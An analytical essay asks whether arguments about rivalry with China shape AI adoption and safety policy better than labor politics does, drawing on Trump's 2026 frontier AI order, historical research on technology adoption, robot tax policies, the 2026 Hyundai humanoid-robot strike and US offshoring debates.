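# Do competitiveness arguments drive national AI adoption and safety policy?

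## The claim and how it can be tested

The competitiveness argument is the claim that a country must adopt a technology, or refrain from regulating it, because rival countries will otherwise gain an economic or strategic lead. It is now common in debates about artificial intelligence. In the United States the rival is China. Phillips (2026) put the risk of falling behind first among the arguments against regulating AI in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*.

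On May 21, 2026, President Donald Trump cited the US lead in AI as his reason for calling off an executive order on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He had invited technology executives to the White House to watch him sign it, and he canceled a few hours beforehand. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and reports that he would do nothing to get in the way of that lead. The order was mild. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), developers could have volunteered their models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the plan.

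Twelve days later Trump signed an order after all. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the May draft "nearly identical" to it. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the main change was a cut in the voluntary review from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and lists one other notable difference, the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials who must confer. China's position in AI is very unlikely to have changed much in those twelve days.

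We cannot tell from Trump's words alone whether fear of losing to China decided either outcome, and the same difficulty arises wherever a government cites a rival. The general question is whether the competitiveness argument predicts what governments do about AI, and whether it predicts this better than labor politics does. Labor politics here means the influence on policy of unions, of workers who fear losing their jobs, and of the parties and officials who answer to them. It is a useful comparison because it often pushes governments in the opposite direction. For example, a minister who hears that a rival will win unless factories automate also hears from factory workers.

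### Two kinds of policy

Adoption policy covers the subsidies, tax credits, procurement and permissive rules that governments use to encourage the use of a technology. Safety policy covers rules that aim to prevent harm from AI systems, such as requirements for testing, disclosure or incident reporting, and limits on release.

American officials have used the language of rivalry for both adoption and safety policy. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI action plan, an adoption policy built on deregulation and infrastructure. In the preamble, which the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* reproduced, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" while competitors race to exploit the technology. The June 2026 order is a soft form of safety policy. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes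 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also presents the order as a way to keep America in the lead, while ruling out any mandatory license for releasing a model.

Competitiveness arguments could easily drive adoption policy without driving safety policy. A tax credit for robots threatens particular jobs, so unions have a reason to fight it. Requiring a month of security testing before a model's release threatens hardly any jobs, and developers have the most at stake. Even if competitiveness arguments reliably overcame union opposition to subsidies, they might have no effect on testing rules.

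The argument also has parts that can fail separately. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 piece in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, separates whether a rule would slow innovation from whether the American lead is so small that a slowdown would matter. It gives reasons to doubt both, noting that safety requirements for cars led to airbags and antilock brakes, and that Chinese models were then well behind American ones. The point about cars still holds, but the assessment of Chinese models is out of date. Whether the argument is sound is also a separate question from whether it influences policy, since officials can act on a bad argument or use a good one as a pretext.

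### Three ways the argument could matter

If officials believe the competitiveness argument and act on it, their policy should change when the rival's position changes or when they learn something new about it.

The competitiveness argument may instead help a coalition that already wants a policy recruit more supporters. For example, company owners who oppose a testing rule for commercial reasons could gain allies among legislators who care about China and have no interest in the companies' profits. The number of people the argument brings in would then matter more than what the coalition's leaders privately believe, and the argument's effect should appear in close decisions, where a few more supporters can change the outcome.

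Officials may instead choose a policy for other reasons and use the competitiveness argument to justify it afterwards. In that case, they would have chosen the same policy without the argument and justified it some other way.

Trump's decision in May fits all of these. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March, called him to object to the order. Kahn describes Sacks as convinced that the United States is in a potentially existential race with China, which suggests he believes the competitiveness argument. Kahn also cites a Politico report that Sacks told Trump voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Someone with no interest in China could raise all of those objections. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites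 a source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation." The source was anonymous and openly scornful of the order's supporters, so the remark deserves limited weight, but nothing Trump said in public rules it out.

Research on a similar, older argument, that globalization leaves governments no choice, suggests that an argument first used as a pretext can become a sincere belief. Hay et al. found that politicians in Britain, France, Germany and Italy frequently appealed to globalization and European integration for strategic reasons, but that over time these ideas became embedded in institutions and limited what political actors thought possible. Similarly, an official who first cites a rival for convenience may have successors who cannot imagine ignoring it. One way to learn what officials believe, beyond their public statements, is to ask them directly. *How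 Policy-Makers (Really) Understand Globalization* does this, using survey data to map the views of British and Irish policy-makers. Speeches are no substitute for such evidence, but they are all that exists for most AI decisions.

### Other explanations for the same decisions

Besides labor, at least four other forces can lead to a decision that officials then describe in terms of rivalry, and the events of May and June 2026 show signs of each.

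Party ideology is the simplest alternative explanation. If it drives policy, rules should change when governments change, whatever rival countries are doing. Trump repealed many of President Joe Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office in 2025 (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*).

Business lobbying predicts that rules will follow what companies want. Axios reported that Trump spoke with Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta between the Wednesday night and the Thursday morning of the canceled signing. Companies have long cited China, against privacy and antitrust bills before AI rules, so lobbying and arguments about rivalry often come together. The two diverged a little in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and Musk publicly agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville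 and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump repeated the next day that "whoever wins AI wins." If he had only been echoing Musk in May, he should have softened by then, though other companies and investors may have been telling him something else.

Safety incidents and scares predict tighter policy regardless of what the rival does. The May order began with a scare. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the big banks to warn them about it.

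Public opinion pointed the same way. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which Kahn cites, 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models before release and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI, so the exact figures may be somewhat high, but more than 60 Trump loyalists also signed a letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models.

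There are more mundane explanations too. In *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. This is hard to reconcile with Kahn's report that executives were already on their way to Washington. Kahn also describes a dispute between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who would test the models. The addition of the Commerce Secretary to the June text looks like a result of that dispute, which had nothing to do with China.

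### Regulatory competition

The competitiveness argument is broader than what economists and political scientists call regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules in response to other governments' rules to keep or attract business. In its best-known form, the race to the bottom, one country lowers a standard to draw in capital and skilled workers. Other countries lose business and revenue, so they lower theirs. Radaelli, in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by loosening its standard, whatever the other does, so both loosen and end up worse off than if they had agreed to hold the standard.

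Competition between jurisdictions can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for cases where one jurisdiction raises its standards and others follow to keep access to its market. Domestic producers that already bear the cost of strict rules may side with public interest groups because they want foreign competitors to bear it too.

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) sets out two conditions for a race. Firms must move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments must shape their rules to affect those moves. The paper surveyed research on labor regulation, environmental protection, corporate governance and finance, and found that both conditions held only in rare circumstances. Political pressure within each jurisdiction was a much more common influence, and it tended to leave rules different from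 place to place. Where rules did converge, governments had more often harmonized them deliberately or imitated one another. Radaelli's earlier review had reached a similar view. Labor costs, access to markets and an existing industrial base mattered more to firms than environmental rules did, and governments showed little inclination to keep cutting standards even inside the European single market, where conditions favored a race.

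The theory may fit AI better than it fits factories. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* that evading a rule costs much less when a company can supply a digital product from a distance. Google, for example, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on copyright law's fair-use defense, and still offered the service to Europeans. Yet Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare even for digital goods, partly because companies know that governments can extend their laws beyond their borders. They expect AI rules to be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation, rather than fully common or set everywhere by one power.

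In May, Trump worried instead that Chinese developers would catch up while American ones waited out a 90-day review. That could happen without Anthropic or any other firm moving abroad to escape the review, so the rarity of regulatory races is only indirect evidence against the competitiveness argument. It does show that observers have often attributed decisions to international pressure when domestic politics explains them better.

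If regulatory competition drives policy, companies should be moving or credibly planning to move, officials should be writing rules with those moves in mind, and governments should loosen their rules soon after another government does, especially where firms can leave easily. If strategic rivalry drives policy, a government's rules should change in response to its rival's capabilities, regardless of the rival's rules. Two governments deregulating in the same year would not prove either explanation, because one may have copied the other.

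### Why counting speeches tells little

Officials make the competitiveness argument for opposite purposes, so counting how often they make it is a poor way to measure its influence.

Take an invented example. A researcher collects 40 decisions about AI, of which 20 loosened rules and 20 tightened them. Officials made the competitiveness argument in 18 of the 20 decisions to loosen, which sounds like strong support for it. They also made it in 16 of the 20 decisions to tighten. For prediction, what matters is the ratio between the two rates, known as the likelihood ratio:

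0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125

A forecaster can update by multiplying the odds of loosening, as judged before hearing the argument, by this ratio. Someone who thought loosening and tightening equally likely should move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 1.125 to 1, which raises the probability of loosening only from 50 percent to about 53. If officials had made the argument in only 4 of the 20 decisions to tighten, the ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, and the probability should rise to about 82 percent.

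In the original version, the forecaster would learn more when officials don't make the competitiveness argument than when they do. Officials left it out of 2 decisions to loosen and 4 to tighten, a ratio of 0.5, so its absence should lower the forecast of loosening from 50 percent to 33 percent. But it is absent in only 6 of the 40 cases.

The decisions of May and June are a small, real example of the problem, since the language of American leadership accompanied both the refusal to sign and the signing. A high ratio would not prove influence either, because officials who loosen rules for ideological reasons and mention China afterwards would also produce a ratio of 4.5.

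### Four better tests

**Timing.** If rivalry drives policy, rules should change after the rival's position does, for instance when a Chinese company releases a model that matches the best American ones. If they change after an election, a lobbying campaign or an accident, another explanation fits better. The opening case fits the competitiveness argument poorly, because China's position had not changed when Trump reversed himself. Rivalry may have shaped the terms, since a 30-day review gives up less of a lead than a 90-day one. But some industry officials had been pushing for 14 days, according to BGR, so lobbying would also explain the cut. Rivalry explains the reversal itself only if the extra 60 days were Trump's whole objection. The timing test is limited because officials may react to intelligence that the public never sees.

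If several governments face China as a rival but choose different policies, that rivalry cannot explain the difference. The comparison also works within one country over time. Biden and Trump both faced China, but Biden built guardrails and Trump repealed them. Comparisons between countries need more care, because only countries with frontier developers have a lead to lose.

A leader would loosen a rule that donors want loosened with or without a rival, so it is more telling when a government offends its supporters or gives up revenue for the sake of the race. Canceling the May order was a mixed case, unwelcome to many Republican voters but welcome to Musk and Zuckerberg. Trump's support for data centers carried more political risk. Superville and Tang note that he kept it up in an election year while politicians of both parties were distancing themselves from the projects over farmland,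 water and electricity bills. A related test, which matters most for international agreements, is whether a government that cites a rival would accept a limit that the rival also accepted.

A separating case is a decision on which the competitiveness explanation and the labor explanation predict different outcomes. If a union wants to keep a machine out and the government believes a rival will gain from its absence, either outcome is evidence for one explanation over the other. Many decisions don't separate the two. Where unions are weak, both explanations predict that a government will subsidize automation, and workers in an exporting firm may want new machines themselves, to keep the plant open. The frontier AI order separates the explanations only weakly. Fear for jobs was part of the public mood behind the demand for controls, so the labor explanation tends to predict signing and the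 competitiveness explanation refusing. But no union's members stood to gain or lose from a 90-day security review, and Trump both refused and signed within two weeks.

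## Industrial machines and robots

Long before AI existed, governments had to choose between new machines and the workers who stood to lose from them. This history offers many more decisions to study than recent AI policy does, and it provides the best statistical evidence for the competitiveness explanation. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) that countries adopt technology faster when states are more evenly matched, because leaders then have more reason to fear falling behind.

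### Two centuries of adoption

Milner and Solstad tracked twenty technologies, including railways, tractors, telephones and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured yearly growth in units per person, such as trucks or kilometers of track, and have more than 90,000 observations. They dropped a technology once its heaviest user began to use less of it, because otherwise a country that sent fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would look technologically backward.

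To measure how evenly power is spread, they start from each state's average share of the world total of six resources: population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. They combine the shares into a standard index of concentration:

concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

Here π is a state's share and n is the number of states. The index is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. If four states had shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares would sum to 0.30 and the index would be about 0.26. With shares of 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent, it would be about 0.38. The observed index has stayed between 0.22 and 0.42.

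In the model, a government chooses how far to support a new technology, on a scale s from 0 to 1. Firms that would lose from the technology offer the government money or votes to hold it back, and consumers offer support for letting it in. These labels are loose, and "firms" can stand for any group of opponents, including workers. With probability p, the country then gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength is a random value between −γ and γ. If the two are close in strength, both escalate and either can win; otherwise the weaker one backs down and takes the loss. The technology makes the country stronger, so it loses disputes less often.

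The competitiveness of the system is τ = p/γ, which rises when disputes are more likely or when states are closer in strength. The government ends up choosing the s that maximizes

3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

where V is the expected payoff from disputes, and g_f and g_c are what the technology itself is worth to firms and to consumers. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. When τ rises, each extra bit of technology adds more to V, so the government supports more of it. Leaders have more to fear, and the opponents also lobby less hard, because they would share in a defeat. The model therefore contains two of the ways in which the competitiveness argument could matter, by moving officials and by thinning out the opposition.

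When concentration falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, expected growth in adoption rises from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year, a larger effect than that of a comparable change in democracy, war or civil war. The result holds when Milner and Solstad leave a country's own resources out of its index, and when they exclude steel and energy, which would otherwise count both as power and as technology. Dropping televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, makes the effect about 20 percent larger. I find this the most persuasive of their checks, because the theory predicts it and a general link between prosperity and peace would not.

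The 90,000 observations provide less evidence than their number suggests, though, because concentration has a single value each year, the same for every country. The test therefore rests on 188 yearly values. Milner and Solstad also ran it on yearly world averages, where concentration alone accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the pace of adoption. But the index moves slowly, with its biggest jumps after major wars, so 188 consecutive years amount to far fewer than 188 independent observations. Changes in concentration help predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. This makes reverse causation less likely, but some third factor could still drive both.

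Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix* reports an estimate of −0.27 for major powers alone and −0.35 for minor powers, and the major-power estimate is much less precise. The United States and China are the major powers in the AI race, so the theory has the weakest support for the countries to which people now apply it most often. The twenty technologies also do not include industrial robots.

The correlation could also have another explanation. A few strong states can agree to withhold technology from everyone else when power is concentrated, but when it is dispersed, sellers compete and technology is easier to buy. Adoption would then speed up even if no leader felt threatened. Milner and Solstad acknowledge this channel but think it matters mainly for cutting-edge and military technology, such as chipmaking machines.

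### Sweden's railways

Their case study of Sweden comes closer to showing a government changing its mind. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways, and private attempts in the 1840s had failed. Large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position, and some opponents said trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853 and dominated the parliamentary session that began in November. Parliament soon approved large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 percent of government revenue on railways.

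The Swedish case does well on the timing test. Everyone in parliament already knew that trains could move troops, so the war explains the change better than a new discovery would. The case is weaker evidence for the theory about the whole system. Concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by the article's estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The Swedes were reacting to a war among their neighbors rather than to a change in the whole system. The opponents they overrode were landowners, so the case provides no evidence about labor.

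### What lobbies can block

Milner and Solstad quote a seemingly contrary estimate that lobbies account for half of the observed variation in how technology spreads. The estimate comes from *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005), which studied 20 technologies in 23 rich countries over about two centuries.

Comin and Hobijn could not measure two centuries of lobbying directly, so they looked for its effects. A new technology threatens existing producers, who can pay to keep it out, only if it has a close predecessor, as the telephone had in the telegraph. If lobbying matters, institutions that make it easy, such as military rule or weak courts, should slow these technologies more than those without a close predecessor. Comin and Hobijn found this for every institution they examined.

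The well-known figure of one half covers only technologies with a close predecessor, and it is calculated after removing the pattern that all countries share in a given period. Milner and Solstad explain that shared pattern, while Comin and Hobijn explain the remaining differences between countries. Both could be right, and the two percentages are not shares of the same total.

The lobbies in the model are producers of the older goods, not unions, so the estimate of one half doesn't measure union power either. Industrial robots are among the twenty technologies, but the classification treats them as having no competing predecessor, on the grounds that they were so much more productive than manual labor. The method therefore assumes that no effective lobby stood in the way of robots, and the estimate is not evidence that unions hold back automation.

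The statistics in both studies measure how far technologies spread, not what governments decided. Milner and Solstad say they need finer data to connect particular government choices to changes in the system. Their index also had the same value for every country in 2017, so it can't by itself explain why South Korea made its support for automation less generous that year while China was paying factories to buy robots. Explaining such differences requires looking at individual decisions.

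### The Luddites

The best-known workers' revolt against machines took place in England between 1811 and 1816, when textile workers known as Luddites smashed the equipment that was undercutting their trades. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), stresses that British governments consistently sided with inventors and factory owners. Competition with other countries was part of the reasoning. After riots in Lancashire in 1779, local magistrates resolved that destroying the machines would only move them abroad and hurt British trade. Carl Benedikt Frey, in *The Technology Trap* (2019), gives more weight to political power, arguing that merchants and manufacturers had gained influence and that rulers had come to see foreign rivals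 as a greater danger than angry workers.

Earlier authorities also faced rivals but often chose differently. Comin and Hobijn list several cases, including one from 1561, when Nuremberg's city council, influenced by a craft guild, acted against the inventor of an improved lathe. Nuremberg had many competitors, but its guild had a say in government. The Luddites had no such influence, since they could not vote and the law banned unions. Britain's response therefore fits the competitiveness explanation, but a government that cared nothing about foreign trade might have done the same.

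### Three robot policies

In August 2017 the new South Korean government of Moon Jae-in proposed cutting the tax credit for equipment that raises productivity, including automation. The share of such investment that companies could deduct from their taxes would fall from 3 to 1 percent for large companies and from 5 to 3 percent for medium-sized ones, and stay at 7 percent for small ones. The proposal reduced a subsidy, though newspapers called it the world's first robot tax. A large company that bought a robot line for 10 billion won would get back 100 million won instead of 300 million, so the line would cost it about 2 percent more.

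The unions had reason to like the cut, since one of the two national federations had endorsed Moon and he had campaigned on jobs. But their main demands that year were a higher minimum wage and permanent contracts for temporary workers. The cut came in a package that also raised the top corporate tax rate from 22 to 25 percent, which parliament passed despite objections that the United States was about to lower its own rate. The government seems to have been more interested in raising money from big companies than in protecting workers from robots, though it could have wanted both.

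The same government changed course in 2019, when business investment was falling, and raised the rates for a year to 2, 5 and 10 percent. In 2021 it folded the credit into a general one for investment. These changes had little visible effect on automation. According to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, South Korea went from 710 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2017 to 1,012 in 2023, the highest figure in the world.

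The European Parliament considered something closer to a real robot tax. A draft report on robotics law by Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, suggested that companies might have to declare how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figure for taxes and social security contributions. Parliament removed that idea before adopting the report on February 16, 2017, by 396 votes to 123. The robotics federation welcomed the result and said a tax would have hurt competitiveness and employment. Delvaux blamed a coalition of liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives for ignoring the risk to jobs.

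The stakes were low because the Parliament cannot propose laws or levy taxes. It was rejecting only a request to consider a tax. The vote also split closely enough along party lines that ideology alone can explain it, without any influence from rivals or unions.

China went furthest in promoting factory automation. Its 2015 industrial strategy, Made in China 2025, warned that the country was being squeezed between rich countries rebuilding their manufacturing and poorer ones offering cheaper labor. A 2016 plan for the robot industry set a target of 100,000 Chinese-brand industrial robots a year by 2020. Local governments had already started. From 2014, Dongguan, a factory city in the southern province of Guangdong, set aside 200 million yuan a year to help companies replace workers with machines. Chinese factories installed about 69,000 industrial robots in 2015. In 2024 they installed about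 295,000, more than the rest of the world combined.

Officials in Guangdong were also worried about rising wages and a shortage of young workers, which would have been a reason to subsidize robots even without foreign rivals. China's only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party, so workers could not organize independently against the subsidies. China's policy therefore fits both the competitiveness explanation and the labor explanation, which also predicts subsidies where workers have no independent unions.

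Demography complicates comparisons of robot adoption between countries. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that aging alone accounts for about 35 percent of the variation. South Korea and China are both aging quickly.

The idea of taxing robots has since come back in the United States. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate labor committee that proposed a robot tax on large corporations. The staff estimated, with the help of ChatGPT, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Three months earlier, Congress had permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. This favors robots over workers more than South Korea's credit ever did, but supporters of this large subsidy for automation mostly talked about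 investment and jobs at home rather than a race with other countries.

### Do unions slow robots down?

The labor explanation assumes that organized workers resist automation, but the evidence is mixed. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini, in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), found that European workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and other advanced technology. Giorgio Presidente, in *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation* (2023), found more robots where institutions favor labor, especially in industries with large investments that owners cannot easily recover. Workers who can threaten to stop an expensive plant can demand a share of its profits, which gives owners a reason to automate.

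In Germany, by contrast, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) found that establishments with works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, had less digital technology on average. The relationship reversed where many employees did physically demanding work, so whether works councils counter or foster digital technology seems to depend on what work the machines would take over.

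These are mostly correlations, and large plants tend to have both works councils and robots. Still, they suggest that strong unions don't simply slow automation. Unions often bargain over its terms, such as retraining, job guarantees and a share of the gains. A government can then favor robots and keep union support, provided that employers pay for what the unions negotiate.

### Humanoid robots at Hyundai

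The 2026 dispute at Hyundai Motor tested this in public. In January the company presented Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and said it would start using the robots in 2028. Daum's *이미 짐 나르는 테슬라 옵티머스, 현대차 공장 문턱도 못 넘은 아틀라스* (2026) reports that Hyundai's share price rose by about 65 percent in just over two weeks.

On January 22, Hyundai's Korean union warned the company not to deploy humanoid robots without its approval and predicted "employment shocks" (DZRH News, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026). The union also accused Hyundai of planning to move production abroad, since its plant in Georgia was due to grow from under 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028 (Lee Min-hyung, *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment*, 2026).

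The competitiveness argument came from the press and the president. Daum's article says that Tesla and Figure AI, another American robot maker, were pulling ahead while the union held Hyundai back. President Lee Jae Myung, a center-left former factory worker, took up the dispute on January 29. The Korea Times (2026) quotes him as saying, "Once the massive wagon starts rolling, we cannot stop it," and he compared the union's stand to the breaking of machines in the age of steam. The Asia Business Daily's *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots, Lee Says "The Massive Wheel Cannot* reports that, because of the risk of polarization, he also said the country should discuss a "basic society," his term for a broader guarantee of living standards. Lee argued that the change was inevitable, which is a little different from arguing that a rival would win.

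The Metal Workers' Union, which includes Hyundai's workers, asked whether the state's role was just to let the cart roll. According to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Says 'The World Is Coming Anyway'... Metal Workers' Union Responds*, it objected to the comparison with the Luddites and said it wanted negotiations because the robots would affect job security. Lee did not soften his position, and in February he thanked Hyundai for a large investment in robotics, hydrogen and AI on the country's west coast and promised more aggressive government support, as The Financial News' *President Lee Thanks Hyundai Motor’s Bold Decision, Vows ‘More Aggressive Government Support’* (2026) reports.

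His government backed the robots but also made it easier for unions to strike over them. Its Yellow Envelope law, passed in 2025, took effect in March 2026. The law widened the grounds for legal strikes to include business decisions that affect working conditions, and it limited the damages that companies can claim from strikers.

By June the union was preparing to use a strike to win job protections against Atlas (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). It began partial strikes in July. A report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea* (2026) describes the July 15 walkout as the first over humanoid robots in the global car industry. Hyundai disputed this, saying that the strike was about pay and conditions and that the first robots would go only to the American plant (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила,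 что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, on the Russian site iXBT).

The settlement suggests that Hyundai was mostly right about the priorities, even if the robots added to the anger. The two sides reached a deal on August 25, after 60 hours of strikes per worker and the first full-day walkout in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts the lost production at around 55,200 vehicles. Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reports that 61.55 percent of voters approved the deal. The terms it lists include higher pay, 500 new technical jobs in 2027 and 2028, and the withdrawal of ten damages cases against the union, but no restrictions on robots.

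On robots, the union got a promise of information about new projects and a joint response to changes in the industry. The Korea Times also reports that Hyundai said both sides regard robotics as essential to the company's competitiveness and survival. That is the company's account, and a union that had just won a raise had little reason to dispute the wording. In September Hyundai opened a center in Georgia to train the robots, and it plans to use about 25,000 of them at Hyundai and Kia plants around the world (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). Because Hyundai is starting in Georgia, the Korean union's contract does not cover the first robots.

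### How well the cases separate the explanations

| Case | Competitiveness explanation predicts | Labor explanation predicts | What happened | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–1816 | Protect the machines | The same, since workers had no vote | Troops and the death penalty | Hardly |
| South Korea's tax credit, 2017 | Keep or raise it | Cut it | Cut by up to two points, partly reversed in 2020 | Somewhat, for labor |
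| European Parliament, 2017 | Reject a robot tax | Depends on the strength of the left | Rejected | Hardly |
| China's robot subsidies, from 2014 | Subsidize | The same, since unions are not independent | Large subsidies | Hardly |
| Hyundai, 2026 | Government backs the robots | A center-left president backs the union or stays out | President backed the robots | Somewhat, for competitiveness |

The two South Korean cases are the most useful because the country and the governing party are the same in both. In 2017 a government with union support made automation slightly more expensive, and in 2026 another told a union to adapt. By then humanoid robots had become an industry in which American and Chinese companies were competing, and a Korean company owned one of the leading developers. Competitiveness can explain the shift, but so can the interests of Hyundai and its shareholders, whose gains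 depended on the same robots. The president's support also required little of the government, since Hyundai had to settle the strike and pay for the deal, and the first robots were going to another country.

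## Offshoring

Offshoring means moving work to another country, usually a cheaper one. For a worker, losing a job this way is much like losing it to a machine, since the employer still gets the work done for less and the job is unlikely to come back. The politics differ because workers can blame foreigners for offshoring.

Both sides of the offshoring debate have appealed to competitiveness. Anderson, in *Outsourcing saves money*, argued that sending jobs abroad can make American companies more productive and competitive. Lieberman (2004), in *Offshore Outsourcing*, drew the opposite conclusion, and his Senate office had published a white paper warning that the United States was losing its competitive edge in high-tech research and services. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, also noted some economists' argument that offshoring could lower living standards if it undermined the country's technological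 leadership. The argument that offshoring helps companies compete is closer to what opponents of AI rules say today, so this section compares that argument with labor politics.

### Mankiw's remarks

On February 9, 2004, N. Gregory Mankiw, chair of President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, presented the annual Economic Report of the President. A reporter asked about outsourcing, which strictly means handing work to another company but was then the usual word for offshoring. Mankiw called it "probably a plus for the economy in the long run." He added that trade displaces some workers, who need help finding new jobs. The next day the Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Bush Supports Shift of Jobs Overseas*.

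Mankiw and his chief of staff, Swagel, recount what followed in *The Politics and Economics of Offshore Outsourcing* (2006). They write that White House aides warned of fury among Republicans from Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan. Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that Mankiw's theory had "failed a basic test of real economics," and a Republican congressman from Illinois called for his resignation. *Bush Team Calls Outsourcing Positive Trade Policy*, from CWA, the union that represents many call-center workers, quotes the union's president, Morton Bahr, calling the remarks outrageous. Economists of both parties defended Mankiw.

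Mankiw argued that trade benefits both countries, because each can specialize in what it makes relatively cheaply and buy the rest. He described the competitiveness argument, in which one country's gain is another's loss, as a basic misunderstanding of trade. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had advised its members to avoid the word "competition" and talk about "growth." It also recommended saying "isolationism" instead of "protectionism," since voters may like the sound of protection. Bush followed that advice in a speech in Cleveland in March, and Mankiw and Swagel report that it briefly put his Democratic opponent, John Kerry, on the defensive.

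The number of jobs at stake was small. Levine (2005), in *Offshoring (a.k.a. Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Insecurity Among U.S. Workers*, cites estimates that offshoring caused between 3 and 10 percent of then-recent net job losses. In government data on mass layoffs from early 2004 to mid-2005, moves abroad accounted for 1.6 percent of jobs lost. Those data miss small layoffs and companies that hired fewer Americans, so the true share was probably higher. But it would have to be many times higher to explain the weak job market.

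Public attention to outsourcing rose and fell with the 2004 election. Four major newspapers mentioned outsourcing more than 1,000 times that year, compared with fewer than 300 in each of the two previous years. Mentions jumped after Mankiw's press conference, rose again just before the November election and then fell.

### What the states passed

States could not easily stop private companies from moving jobs abroad, but they controlled their own contracts. Schmit, writing in USA Today in August 2004, counted more than 100 offshoring bills in almost 40 states. More than half would have barred the state from hiring companies that did any of the work overseas, and most of the bills died.

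Counts of enacted offshoring laws vary with what people include. Anderson found five laws in 2004. The National Conference of State Legislatures, whose figures Sourcingmag reproduces, found laws in only two states, Tennessee and Illinois. The Washington State Legislature's *Legislation on Offshore Outsourcing Enacted in Other States*, which a legislative lawyer prepared for a February 2005 hearing, covers six states, none of which banned overseas work outright.

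| State | What the measure did |
|---|---|
| Alabama | Encouraged public bodies to use professional services based in the state |
| Colorado | Allowed agencies to move state employees' work abroad if they protected quality and privacy |
| Illinois | Made vendors disclose overseas work, which officials could then weigh in awarding the contract |
| Indiana | Gave Indiana businesses a price preference of 1 to 5 percent |
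| North Carolina | Preferred American products and services, but only at equal price and quality |
| Tennessee | Allowed a preference for data-entry and call-center work done by people authorized to work in the United States |

The measures that passed easily were inexpensive. Tennessee's passed by votes of 29 to 1 and 96 to 0, according to the bill tracker of the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favors free trade.

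Democratic legislatures in Maryland, Massachusetts and California also passed bills, but the states' Republican governors vetoed them. Maryland's bill would only have let agencies consider where a contractor did the work. Mitt Romney of Massachusetts said his state's bill could raise costs. In California, Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed five bills in one day, including one that would have required contractors to use only workers in the United States.

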